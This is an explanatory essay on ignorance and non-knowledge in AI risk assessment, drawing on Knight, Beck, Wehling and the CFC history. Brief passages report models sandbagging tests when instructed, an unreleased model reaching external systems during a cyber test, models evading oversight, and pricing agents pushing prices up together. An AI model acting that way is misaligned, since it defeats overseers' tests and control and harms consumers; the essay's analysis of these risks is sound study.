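# Non-knowledge and ignorance in the assessment of advanced AI risk

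## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance in assessments of advanced AI

Non-knowledge, or ignorance in a neutral sense, is the absence of knowledge that would matter to a decision. Sociologists and philosophers of science study what causes it, who has it and how people use it. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments have to decide whether to train, release or restrict AI models before anyone knows everything the models will do. They base many of these decisions on risk assessments, which are judgements of what harm a model could cause and how likely that harm is. These assessments require facts about the model, the people who might misuse it and the defences those people would face, but many of those facts are missing.

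Risk by definition involves some lack of knowledge. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson observes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that if a factory's owners know whether it will explode, they have no reason to speak of a risk of explosion. The usual methods for handling risk come from economics, engineering and insurance, and they work best when the assessor knows what may go wrong and roughly how often it does.

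### The risk formula

Safety engineers commonly write

risk = probability × size of harm

or R = p × C, where C stands for the consequence. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry this definition over to AI: they combine the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse with the severity of the outcomes.

Suppose an insurer holds records for 10,000 similar warehouses, and 20 of them burn down in a typical year. The probability that a given warehouse burns down is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.002 a year. If a fire destroys €5 million of goods, then by the formula the risk is 0.002 × €5 million = €10,000 per warehouse per year. A sprinkler system that halves the number of fires saves €5,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying at €3,000 a year but not at €8,000. If the true probability were ten times smaller, the sprinklers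 would save only €500 a year and would not be worth buying even at €3,000.

The insurer could make this calculation because it had a complete list of outcomes (the warehouse burns or it does not) and could estimate their probability from the records of 10,000 similar buildings. It could also trace the harm to a cause, so it could tell what difference a sprinkler would make.

Environmental damage often breaks these conditions, as the sociologist Peter Wehling explains in a chapter of *Risiko* (2014), a volume from Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. Nobody can sensibly trace climate change to one person's decision to drive to work. Wehling adds that people must be able to notice the harm once it has happened, a condition that is easy to overlook. Industry began to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, around 1930. Scientists first suggested that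 CFCs might damage the ozone layer more than forty years later, in the mid-1970s, and measurements confirmed it about ten years after that.

### Chances without numbers, outcomes without names

Economists were the first to notice the weakness in the probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that someone can measure, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for the rest. Knight thought uncertainty arises because a situation is so nearly unique that nobody can assemble a group of similar cases. Warehouses form such a group, but a businessman's judgements about new ventures mostly do not.

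Knight conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference to a person facing a single decision, who will turn a guess into odds and act on them as on any others. It makes a large difference to an insurer, who can pool measurable risks until the total loss becomes predictable but can pool one-off judgements only slightly. Knight also set apart decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake, since these cannot be treated as one case among many. Catastrophic risks from AI raise the same difficulty for a whole society.

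The British economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability about the prospect of a European war or the date at which a new invention will be obsolete: "We simply do not know." People must still act, so they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, stresses that Keynes saw uncertainty as a matter of degree and quantifiable risk as the special case.

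In these examples one can at least name the possible outcomes, such as war or peace, or a high or low price. Knight mentioned, "for completeness", occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that missing them could hardly be blamed on poor judgement, but did not develop the idea. The British philosopher of technology David Collingridge took it up in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge added a fourth category to the familiar decisions under certainty, risk and uncertainty, namely decisions under ignorance, in which nobody can determine all the consequences beforehand.

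New technologies regularly lead to such decisions. Genus and Stirling quote the book's explanation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control "has become costly and slow". Collingridge therefore favoured choices that people can later correct.

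The economists Malte Faber and John Proops defined ignorance most fully, in work partly written with the philosopher and economist Reiner Manstetten. They illustrate it with a visitor to a racecourse. The visitor knows which horses are running and assigns a probability to each, which is risk. The visitor also knows that bad weather could cancel the races but has no probability for it, which is uncertainty. One day the visitor finds that a shopping mall has replaced the racecourse, an outcome the visitor had never considered, even as an unlikely one. This is ignorance, which Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992), in *Humankind and the Environment*, describe as a situation where people may not recognise all the possible outcomes before they occur, or may not even know the area in which outcomes will fall.

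The clause about the area goes further than much of the earlier literature. Faber and colleagues contrast it with the question of which personal computers will be on sale in two years. Nobody can list the models, but everyone knows they will be personal computers. With CFCs, nobody knew to look in the upper atmosphere.

Risk, uncertainty and ignorance all arise in assessing AI. A company can count in its logs how often its customer-service model misstates the refund rules, so this is a risk in Knight's sense. Whether a criminal group will use a model to shut down a hospital's network is uncertain, because the outcome is easy to describe but there are too few similar cases to calculate a rate. Nobody can give a current example of ignorance, because describing a harm makes it a known possibility.

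### Wynne's objection

In *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992), the British sociologist of science Brian Wynne argued that ignorance is built into the way people define a risk. On this view, risk, uncertainty and ignorance are not points on a single scale from much knowledge to none. Whoever defines a risk has to choose which harms to count, where to look and for how long, and the finished estimate does not show what those choices left out.

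The history of CFCs fits the argument well. Before industry adopted the gases, researchers assessed them for toxicity and flammability, among other things. Even tests ten times as precise would not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer. Joseph Farman and colleagues reported the ozone hole in 1985. *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019) states that NASA had missed the hole in its own, more precise satellite data because its staff had programmed a filter that treated changes of that size as false readings.

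Attention to past dangers can also lead people to miss new ones. In the 1950s, the maker of the sleeping pill thalidomide advertised it as unusually safe because, unlike older pills, it could not be used for suicide. The drug caused severe birth defects. Wehling's chapter in the Leopoldina volume cites the case to show how looking for an earlier product's faults can hide those of its successor. Numbers may also hide ignorance behind an appearance of authority, as Faber and colleagues say of the low probabilities of a reactor meltdown that experts asserted before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

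Scientific advisers have found the objection hard to use. Wynne reproduces an exchange from a 2001 public meeting in London between a member of a government biotechnology commission and the chair of the committee that advised ministers on releasing genetically modified organisms. The commission member asked whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns", things we do not know that we do not know. The chair asked which ones. When told that nobody could specify them in advance, the chair refused to attach a warning to the committee's advice, on the grounds that scientists have to be specific.

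The chair had a point, since no laboratory can test for a harm that nobody can describe. Wynne replies that one can still identify conditions that make surprises more likely. One such condition is haste, because firms should expect more surprises the faster they try to earn returns from a lively but immature science. Commercial AI meets that condition, since it moves quickly and rests on models that their makers can barely explain.

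Research can still address ignorance despite the objection. A new question put the harm to ozone on the list: once scientists had proposed that CFCs might cause it, others could look for it. In *Scientific Nonknowledge and Its Political Dynamics*, Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues (2010) add that science also creates ignorance, because its interventions in the world have effects that scientists often cannot recognise in time. More research therefore does not steadily reduce what remains unknown.

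### How a frontier developer assesses risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Documents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, show the main steps of an assessment in 2026: the developer names hazards, runs evaluations, compares the results with thresholds and publishes a report.

The first step in an assessment is to choose which hazards to examine. Anthropic's first risk report under version 3 of its safety policy covers a few catastrophic risks that the company considers particularly salient. OpenAI takes part of its list from the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers catastrophic risks as defined in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and systemic risks as defined in the European Union's AI Act. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for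 the risk that a model evades oversight, to some that the company uses only internally. To draw up such a list, a developer needs to know what harms are possible and how a model could contribute to them. Wynne's objection applies most directly to this step, because the later steps mostly examine harms that are already on the list.

The developer then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. It needs to know that the test measures the ability that would matter outside the laboratory. Even a perfect test would leave most of the formula's terms unknown. If a model solves 80 of 100 hacking exercises, an assessor still has to find out how many criminals would use it, which targets they would choose, how often defenders would stop them and what a successful attack would cost. Touzet and colleagues found that public estimates of AI risk are largely limited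 to such capability scores. They argue that a score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output, which should be expressed in units of likelihood and harm.

Next the developer compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability requires safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Anthropic's original policy also tied required protections to levels of capability, and the company promised to pause if it could not provide them in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI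 governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

A developer that applies a threshold needs to know whether the model has crossed it and whether the safeguards will hold. It also needs to decide how much danger is tolerable, a value judgement that tests cannot settle. Thresholds also become outdated quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its rules after an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cyber test.

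Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate sections on what the company's risk reports contain, what it may redact and how outsiders review them. Anthropic withheld one appendix of its first report under the new policy. When part of a report is withheld, it is hard for readers to judge whether the missing pages would change its conclusion.

Knowledge is incomplete at every one of these steps, and Touzet and colleagues explain why so much is missing. They use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean incomplete knowledge of AI systems, which includes ignorance as well as uncertainty in the narrow sense. AI has little history from which to estimate frequencies, and researchers have left large parts of the subject unanalysed. Outside researchers often lack access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Developers train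 a model by using an automatic procedure to fit billions or trillions of these numbers to data, rather than designing it component by component as engineers design an aeroplane, so they have no blueprint of its internal logic. Laboratory tests are also unlikely to establish how a model will behave in other surroundings. Touzet and colleagues expect this kind of uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI in the present way.

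Touzet and colleagues want more modelling, in which developers write out each causal path from hazard to harm and estimate its likelihood and severity. Where necessary, developers would question experts in a structured way and report how uncertain those experts are. Such modelling would improve on test scores alone, and tracing the paths may reveal harms that nobody had listed. However, the resulting probabilities would often remain opinions in Knight's sense, and nobody can prove that a set of scenarios is complete.

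The paper's explanations for these gaps also differ in ways that a single heading such as "uncertainty" hides. The historical record will grow with time. The developer already has the model's weights, and only outsiders lack them. Nobody, inside the company or out, can yet read a model's full reasoning from its weights. A regulator who treats these gaps alike may wait for research when the remedy is access, or demand documents that do not exist. When people speak of a technology's unknown risks, Wehling suggests asking for whom they are unknown, and why. Ulrich Beck, the sociologist of the "risk society", sorted kinds of non-knowledge along similar lines. Wehling's questions also apply to any fact that an AI risk assessment lacks.

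## Beck's kinds of non-knowledge

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) made his name with a theory of risk and later turned to non-knowledge. He set out the theory in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), published in English as *Risk Society* in 1992. Beck argued that the gravest dangers to industrial countries now come from their own activities, whereas earlier societies had most to fear from floods, famines and earthquakes. Science and industry have made many of these natural dangers less deadly, but they have also created new ones, such as nuclear accidents, global warming and financial crises. The new dangers are unintended side effects of the activities that make countries rich.

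A risk society, for Beck, is one that spends more and more of its effort on dangers it has produced itself. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) called it irrelevant whether the modern world is objectively safer than others, because people who expect a disaster feel compelled to act either way. He therefore defined risk as the anticipation of catastrophe and denied that it is just probability multiplied by harm.

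The lecture describes three features of global risks. First, they are not confined to one place. Climate change crosses every border, and a financial crisis involves so many people that nobody can reliably trace its causes. Second, global risks are incalculable, partly because of what scientists do not know and partly because people disagree about values. Third, the damage cannot be compensated for in the way an insurer pays for a burnt warehouse, because no payment can restore a climate that has changed irreversibly.

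Some AI risks fit this description. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model in any country, there are few past cases from which to calculate the risk, and nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic that a model had helped start. A customer-service model that misstates the refund rules has none of these three features.

### The dispute with Giddens and Lash

*Reflexive Modernity*, a chapter in a book about Beck, explains that he saw the risk society as a new phase of modernity rather than its end. He called this phase reflexive modernity. The sociologists Anthony Giddens and Scott Lash used the same vocabulary, and the three published *Reflexive Modernization* together in 1994, though they disagreed about what drives the change to this new phase.

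Giddens thought that modern societies change through knowledge. People keep revising what they do in light of new information, including what social scientists find out about them. A couple thinking of marriage, for example, has heard about divorce rates. Lash gave more room to art and shared traditions, but Beck thought that Lash, too, had people changing society by reflecting on it. Beck put non-knowledge first. He argued that industrial societies undermine their own foundations through side effects that nobody has noticed, so the process is closer to a reflex than to reflection. *The politics of non-knowing* (2012), which Beck wrote with Peter Wehling, applies the idea to the financial crisis that began in 2007. Bankers who made a show of their knowledge did not understand the products they had sold, and states came close to bankruptcy as a result.

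The history of CFCs partly supports each side. Non-knowledge explains how damage to the ozone layer could build up for decades. But a danger can't give anyone a reason to pass a law until someone knows about it, and governments agreed to cut production of the gases in 1987, after scientists had found the damage.

If Giddens is right, more research should make societies better at steering themselves. Beck doubted this. Agencia TSS's *Ulrich Beck, risk and technology* quotes his remark in *World Risk Society* (1999) that "more and better knowledge often means more uncertainty". The philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz had made a similar point more sharply in the 1980s. According to Wehling's *Why Science Does Not Know*, Ravetz held that our knowledge grows exponentially but our relevant ignorance grows even faster, and that science generates this ignorance.

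Research often only reveals ignorance that already existed, as when sonar showed how much of the ocean floor was unmapped, but it can also create new ignorance. Chemists did this when they made CFCs, because the process by which these gases destroy ozone did not exist before. Ravetz called such ignorance "man-made", and ignorance about how AI models behave is man-made in the same sense.

### The types in *World at Risk*

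Beck distinguished several kinds of non-knowledge in *World at Risk* (2009; German original 2007). *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis* (Mythen and Walklate, 2016) lists four: provisional non-knowledge, unacknowledged non-knowledge, conscious inability to know and unconscious inability to know. Other summaries add a fifth, wilful ignorance. It belongs in any workable list, regardless of who added it, because none of the other four describes a person who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it.

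Provisional non-knowledge is a gap that research can be expected to close. For example, nobody knows whether a new drug raises blood pressure until someone runs a trial. Scientists are comfortable with this type because it gives them problems to work on. The American sociologist Robert Merton called it "specified ignorance" when researchers state what they do not yet know and need to find out.

Unacknowledged non-knowledge is a gap in knowledge that the holder does not notice or does not admit. In his lecture, Beck mocks ministers who have their children eat hamburgers to prove that everything is safe, alluding to Britain's BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. Scientists later linked infected beef to a fatal brain disease in people. In *Living and coping with world risk society*, Beck also blames economists for neglecting Keynes's warning about what nobody can calculate. He thinks this denial helped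 cause the financial crisis. That is hard to prove, since bad loans and heavy borrowing would have done damage even if economists had admitted the limits of their knowledge.

Someone with such a gap need not be dishonest. In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Michael Smithson describes research by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who found that most people think they understand how things work in far more depth than they do. Rozenblit and Keil ruled out self-serving motives as the main cause. People get by with little knowledge because others rarely ask them to explain what they believe.

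Wilful ignorance means avoiding a fact that one suspects and could find out, as when a manager leaves an audit report unopened. It differs from the unacknowledged kind because the manager already has some idea of what the report contains. Researchers have studied this behaviour in laboratory experiments.

Conscious inability to know means that people recognise a gap in their knowledge but cannot close it, at least in time for the decision. Wehling's chapter in the Leopoldina volume gives the example of the roughly 100,000 chemical substances that industry has made and used. Nobody can test all their effects and interactions. The substances form about 5 billion pairs, and testing a thousand pairs a day would take more than 13,000 years.

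Unconscious inability to know means that people cannot know something and are unaware that there is something they cannot know. Beck's lecture gives the example of CFCs, whose harm "no one could know or even suspect" when chemists invented them. Such gaps are unknown unknowns, but the category excludes unknown unknowns that people could have discovered. For example, a firm may have no idea that its product is dangerous even though it could have found out by calling a competitor.

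Beck's term "organised irresponsibility" describes institutions that jointly produce a hazard while no single one can be held to account for it. Mythen and Walklate think it is closely linked to non-knowledge, but it is not one of Beck's types of non-knowledge, because it concerns how responsibility is arranged rather than what people don't know.

The weakness of the list is that its types are based on different criteria, so a single gap can belong to several at once. Whether a gap is "provisional" depends on whether research can close it, whether it is "unacknowledged" depends on whether the holder admits it, and whether it is "wilful" depends on whether the holder wants it closed. For example, if a company has never wondered whether its model gives worse advice in some languages, its gap is unacknowledged, and it is also provisional because a week of testing would close it.

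### Wehling's three dimensions

Peter Wehling, Beck's co-author on the politics of non-knowing, avoids this overlap by asking the questions separately. In his chapter in the Leopoldina volume, he criticizes many typologies of ignorance for having no clear system or for merely setting one supposedly clear-cut type against another. He instead proposes three dimensions, each a continuum between two extremes.

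One dimension is how aware people are of what they do not know. At one end, they know precisely what is missing, such as the exact time they are meeting friends. At the other end, they have no idea that anything is missing. People partly recognise or only suspect the gaps in between.

Another of Wehling's dimensions, which he calls intentionality, is how far a gap in knowledge can be attributed to what somebody did or failed to do. The name is misleading, because he does not require an intention. The dimension ranges from deliberately declining to find something out to ignorance that nobody could have avoided, with lack of interest, poor routines and inquiries broken off too early in between. Cases in the middle can be contested, as thalidomide shows. Its maker may have been unable to foresee the birth defects however hard it tried, or it may have failed to do research that would have revealed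 them.

The remaining dimension is how long the gap in knowledge lasts. Some gaps will close within a week, some never will, and many last a long time but could in principle be closed. If an abandoned factory's records are lost, nobody may know which poisons lie under it, but workers can start cleaning the soil and learn from what they find. If an event left no witnesses, documents or traces, nobody can investigate it this way.

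Wehling's three dimensions handle borderline cases better than a list of types does. Suppose that a company's engineers vaguely feel that a safety test is too easy, but the company has no procedure for raising such doubts and the test goes out unchanged. Under Beck's list, one has to classify this ignorance as either unacknowledged or wilful, and neither term is fair. On Wehling's account, the engineers were partly aware of the gap, it is attributable to the company because of a poor routine, and it would have been easy to close. This description doesn't require proof of a motive. It is less convenient in parliamentary debate, however, because a position on three scales takes longer to state than "wilful ignorance".

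Wehling also uses the dimensions to show where people disagree. People often agree on the facts about a technology but dispute how much its makers should have known, or how long the uncertainty will last. With fracking and nanoparticles, one side sees small gaps in knowledge that research will soon fill, while the other expects harms that nobody has yet imagined.

### The case of CFCs

Industry valued CFCs for their stability, which also let the gases survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. There they split and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed this in 1974, about a decade before measurements confirmed the damage. Beck's lecture conflates ozone loss with global warming, to which CFCs contribute by a different route, but this does not affect the point about ignorance.

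On Beck's list, the period before 1974 looks like unconscious inability to know. After 1974 the gap was provisional, since measurements could settle the matter, and for anyone who dismissed the hypothesis it was also unacknowledged. Wehling's dimensions produce a less tidy account:

| | About 1930 to 1974 | 1974 to the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Beck's list | Unconscious inability to know | Provisional, and unacknowledged by those who dismissed the hypothesis |
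| Awareness of the gap | None | A definite hypothesis |
| Attributable to someone | Open to dispute | In part, for example through NASA's data filter |
| Duration | More than forty years | About ten years |

The two schemes differ most over the first period. "Inability" implies that nobody could have known, which is less certain than Beck makes it sound. Since the gases did not break down, people could have asked where they went. Whether somebody should have asked in 1935 or 1960 is a historical question, and calling the ignorance "inability" settles it before anyone has looked at the evidence.

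A defender of the chemists could cite Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist whose 1935 book Wehling discusses. Fleck argued that scientists learn to see by joining a community with a shared style of thought, and that this training also keeps them from seeing what does not fit. Chemists who had learnt to ask whether a gas was flammable or poisonous were doing their job well when they overlooked the upper atmosphere. If Fleck is right, the way science works can explain the gap without any individual being at fault.

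NASA's part in the second period is easier to judge. The staff whose filter rejected the low ozone readings did not want to remain ignorant, so their ignorance was not "wilful", and calling it "provisional" leaves out their role in it. Wehling's dimension of attributability covers poor routines such as this filter.

### Five statements about an AI system

Imagine a company that has released a general-purpose AI model. A government official asks what the company does not know about it, and the staff reply:

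1. "We have not yet tested whether its medical advice is worse in Swahili than in English."
2. "Our tests found no sign that it could help someone make a biological weapon."
3. "To protect privacy, we do not look at what customers use it for."
4. "Nobody can check its answer to every possible question."
5. "We could not have known that two shops' pricing agents would push prices up together."

The untested medical advice is a case of provisional non-knowledge. The company will want to describe it that way, because "not yet known" implies that an answer is coming. A Kenyan health official may agree that the gap is temporary but blame the company, which could have run the test before it released the model.

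The statement about biological weapons sounds like knowledge, and it is if the tests were thorough. If the testers gave up early or asked the wrong questions, the company has an unacknowledged gap in its knowledge. Wehling's chapter quotes the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who says that the more thorough a search has been, the more an empty result counts as knowledge that the thing is not there. When a search is only partly thorough, it is hard to tell knowledge from ignorance. A critic and a company can therefore read the same test report and disagree about whether there is a gap.

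A company that does not look at how its customers use its system may be wilfully ignorant, or it may be keeping a promise of privacy. Which description fits depends on what the company suspects. Privacy is a weaker excuse if the company has received complaints about fraud and still declines to look. The company could also count types of use without reading individual conversations, which would make the choice between privacy and knowledge less stark than the statement implies.

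Nobody can check every answer a model could give, which is a conscious inability to know. Even a ten-word question, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 words, can take 100,000<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>50</sup> forms, though most are nonsense. But an official may not need every answer. A well-chosen sample can show how often the model gives dangerous instructions to ordinary users, so the company can use its real inability to check everything as an excuse for not running a test that it could have run. A sample is less useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who searches for the one question that defeats the safeguards.

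The company claims unconscious inability to know in the case of the pricing agents. But economists had already written about pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. Some people therefore knew of the risk, and the company either did not read the research or did not connect it with its own product. This counts as bad luck or negligence depending on how much research one expects a company that sells such agents to read.

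The labels matter because each supports a different policy. If a gap in knowledge is provisional, a government can fund research and let the product stay on sale, but the case for limiting the product's use is stronger if nobody can close the gap in time. Wilful ignorance can justify penalties, while a company that could not have known has a claim to leniency. Each party therefore has an interest in which label is used. Wehling warns against taking people's statements about their own ignorance at face value, since not having known can protect them from moral, political or legal responsibility. People also attribute ignorance to others to silence them, as when experts dismiss a worried public as uninformed or critics say that inventors do not know what they are doing.

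Beck explains in his lecture why these arguments are seldom between equals. Some people have far more power than others to define what counts as a risk, and they can use it to reduce their own risks and increase other people's. In AI, the developer chooses many of the tests and writes much of the report, so it usually proposes the label first.

### Objections to Beck

In *Risk as zombie category* (2016), the sociologist Matthias Gross argues that "risk" has become what Beck called a "zombie category", a concept that sociologists keep using although it no longer fits the world. Beck had applied the phrase to concepts such as class and nation. Gross reasons that if modern dangers really are beyond calculation, a word that comes from calculation no longer describes them, and Beck should have complemented or even replaced it with a theory of not knowing. Beck turned to non-knowledge relatively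 late, although Georg Simmel had introduced the idea into sociology long before.

Beck's definition of risk as anticipated catastrophe is a partial answer, because people can anticipate a catastrophe without calculating its probability. But it does not cover CFCs in 1930, when nobody anticipated a catastrophe. Wehling's chapter defends the word "risk" better. Governments and companies still organise their work around risk assessment and risk management, so sociologists who study them need the term. But Wehling also concedes that Beck's habit of using "risk" and "non-knowledge" side by side makes them look interchangeable. Gross is therefore right about the theory, but abolishing the word would not help people who have to read a company's risk report. They need to notice when "risk" refers to something nobody has measured.

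Critics have complained more often that Beck described vast social changes on thin evidence. Mythen and Walklate, who admire Beck, accept this criticism of his early work. They also show why the theory is hard to test. Beck would agree that risk had replaced class as the main thing that determines people's security, but he would also agree that poorer people are more exposed to risk. Mythen and Walklate defend this ambiguity as deliberate provocation and recommend taking individual concepts from Beck without the whole theory. They add that critics have done little of the missing research themselves, and that social scientists know very little about how ordinary people deal with not knowing.

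That last reply shows that others share the fault, but it does not supply the evidence. The advice to take the concepts separately is more useful. Even a reader who rejects the claim that the world entered a new age in the late twentieth century can find it helpful to distinguish a gap in knowledge that research will close from one that it will not. A typology needs to sort cases clearly and draw attention to differences that matter. Beck's list does the first poorly, for the reasons given above, but does the second well.

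Smithson raises a difficulty for both Beck and Wehling. Ignorance is always attributed by somebody to somebody. With unknown unknowns, one has to keep track of who is making the claim, who is unaware of the gap and whose gap it is. An auditor can say of a developer, "They do not realise that they have never tested this." The developer cannot say this of itself in the present tense, because it would be either claiming to hold a belief that it also thinks false or naming the thing it says it is unaware of. It can say that it has probably missed something, but it cannot say what.

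So nobody can describe a particular gap in their own knowledge as an "unconscious inability to know" while they still have it. They can apply the term to other people or to their own past, which is why the company with the pricing agents spoke in the past tense. Smithson's remedy is to seek out people whose knowledge differs from one's own, though he observes that most of us choose friends with the same blind spots. People with different backgrounds could have caught the company's mistake about prices, but in 1930 there may have been nobody who could have warned the makers of CFCs.

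Even if ignorance is a matter of attribution, the labels are more than opinions, because some attributions are better supported than others. Dated records of who raised a question, when, and what answer they got help to decide between them. Such records also protect the accused against errors of hindsight. Smithson describes experiments from the 1970s in which psychologists such as Baruch Fischhoff asked people how likely various political events were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events that had since happened, people tended to remember giving higher odds than they actually had. Anyone who says after an accident that the danger was obvious may be making the same mistake.

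### An early application to AI

White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, applied this line of research to AI, drawing on Gross's work on non-knowledge. They argue that neither developers nor outsiders fully understand AI systems, and they name three limits to knowledge. Nobody can learn everything about how a system will behave before people use it. New knowledge makes researchers aware of more that they do not know. Some unknown unknowns will always remain, so their effects will be surprising.

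White and Lidskog take an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose student trained a neural network to tell photographs with animals from photographs without them. The network learned to look for blurred backgrounds, because photographers often blur the background behind animals, so it could give the right answers for a reason nobody had intended. White and Lidskog recommend more research into how AI systems fail outside the laboratory. Since surprises will remain, they also want the places that use such systems to have measures ready to limit the harm.

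Parts of the article are out of date. Its technical examples are mostly image classifiers trained on pictures that people had labelled, while today's general-purpose models learn largely from unlabelled text. White and Lidskog set superintelligence aside as hypothetical, but OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers the risk that a model evades oversight. The European Union's AI Act, only a proposal when they wrote, is now law. They also wrote that a neural network cannot report the patterns it has learned, so people can learn about them only by watching how it responds to new input. Language models can now write out steps of reasoning, and researchers can inspect some of their internal workings, but neither method gives a complete account.

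The limit on what developers can learn before release still holds, but it combines two problems. White and Lidskog attribute it partly to time and cost, and partly to the fact that nobody can understand a trained network from the inside. A developer can spend more on testing or delay a release, so it bears some responsibility for gaps in its knowledge caused by rushing. But it cannot buy a method for understanding networks from the inside, because nobody has invented one.

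## Ignorance that research can remove and ignorance that it cannot

Two of Beck's types of non-knowledge are provisional non-knowledge, or what is "not yet known", and inability to know, or what "cannot be known". They differ in whether research can close the gap in knowledge before people must decide. People in disputes about AI often agree that there is a gap and disagree only about which type it is.

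In *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher separates facts that nobody knows from facts that nobody can know. Nobody knows what Caesar ate on the morning of his murder, but a document recording it could in theory still turn up. When a particular unstable atom will decay is unknowable, because decay is random. Other facts are knowable, but not by anyone alive at the time. Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, because the Romans had no concept of the element.

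AI assessments contain gaps of all these kinds. A company that deleted its logs may never learn what its model told a customer last spring, though it could have kept the logs. Developers usually set models to generate text partly at random, so nobody can predict an answer's exact wording, but anyone can measure how often the answers are wrong. Today's models may also have important properties that researchers have no concept for yet, just as the Romans had no concept of tungsten.

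People can disagree about whether research can remove our ignorance of how neural networks work. A developer that funds such research will say that people cannot yet read a large model's reasoning from its weights. A critic may reply that companies replace their models faster than the methods improve, so nobody will be able to read any given model before it goes on sale. Both can be right, because the developer is talking about what science may eventually achieve and the critic about what anyone will know at release.

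### "We found no harm, so the system is safe"

Much of the evidence for the safety of AI models comes from searches that found nothing. Logic textbooks list "nobody has proved it, so it is false" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Douglas Walton, the philosopher whom Wehling cites on thorough searches, defended a careful version of the argument, which needs the premise that people would know by now if the claim were true. A clerk who cannot find a name on a passenger list can reasonably conclude that the person is not on the flight if the list is complete, but can conclude very little if half of it is missing.

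Written out in full for an AI model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Testers looked for certain kinds of harmful behaviour.
2. They found none.
3. If the model were prone to such behaviour, the tests would probably have revealed it.
4. The model behaves in use as it does in tests.
5. The testers looked for every kind of harm that matters.
6. Therefore the model is safe.

Test reports usually document what the testers looked for and found, but readers often have to take on trust that the tests would have caught the behaviour, that they resemble real use and that the list of harms is complete. Even if all of that is true, "safe" can only mean that any remaining danger is small.

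The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that models could "sandbag" (deliberately do worse on a test than they are able to) when told to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the report, adds that there was not yet evidence of models doing so spontaneously. The significance of that lack of evidence depends heavily on the quality of the search, and sandbagging would itself interfere with the search, because a model that sandbags successfully gets a low score, as does a model that lacks the ability.

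Finding no evidence of sandbagging is still some evidence against it, because testers would probably have noticed a model that sandbagged often and clumsily. Testers can find out how strong this evidence is by checking their methods on known cases. AISI, for example, ran an automated monitor for cheating in test runs on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI still describes its counts as lower bounds.

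### What a thousand clean trials show

Suppose that a model has a fixed chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and that testers run *n* independent trials drawn from ordinary use. The chance that every trial goes well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves open, statisticians commonly ask which *p* would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

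(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 trials, *p* is about 0.3%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were any higher, testers would see no failures less than one time in twenty.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
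|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | About 300 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero, since the bound is not a forecast. A thousand clean trials are also strong evidence against a failure rate as high as 1%, because a model that failed that often would pass them all only about once in 23,000 attempts. But a model that fails once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times a day in the example, would pass them all about nine times out of ten.

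Whether this matters depends on the harm. Three thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were clumsy translations, but a disaster if they were wrong drug doses. If the highest acceptable failure rate is one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, a person would need 250,000 hours to judge them all, or about 125 years of full-time work. Another model can judge them faster, but it will miss some failures. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 trials with no detected failures doubles to 0.6%.

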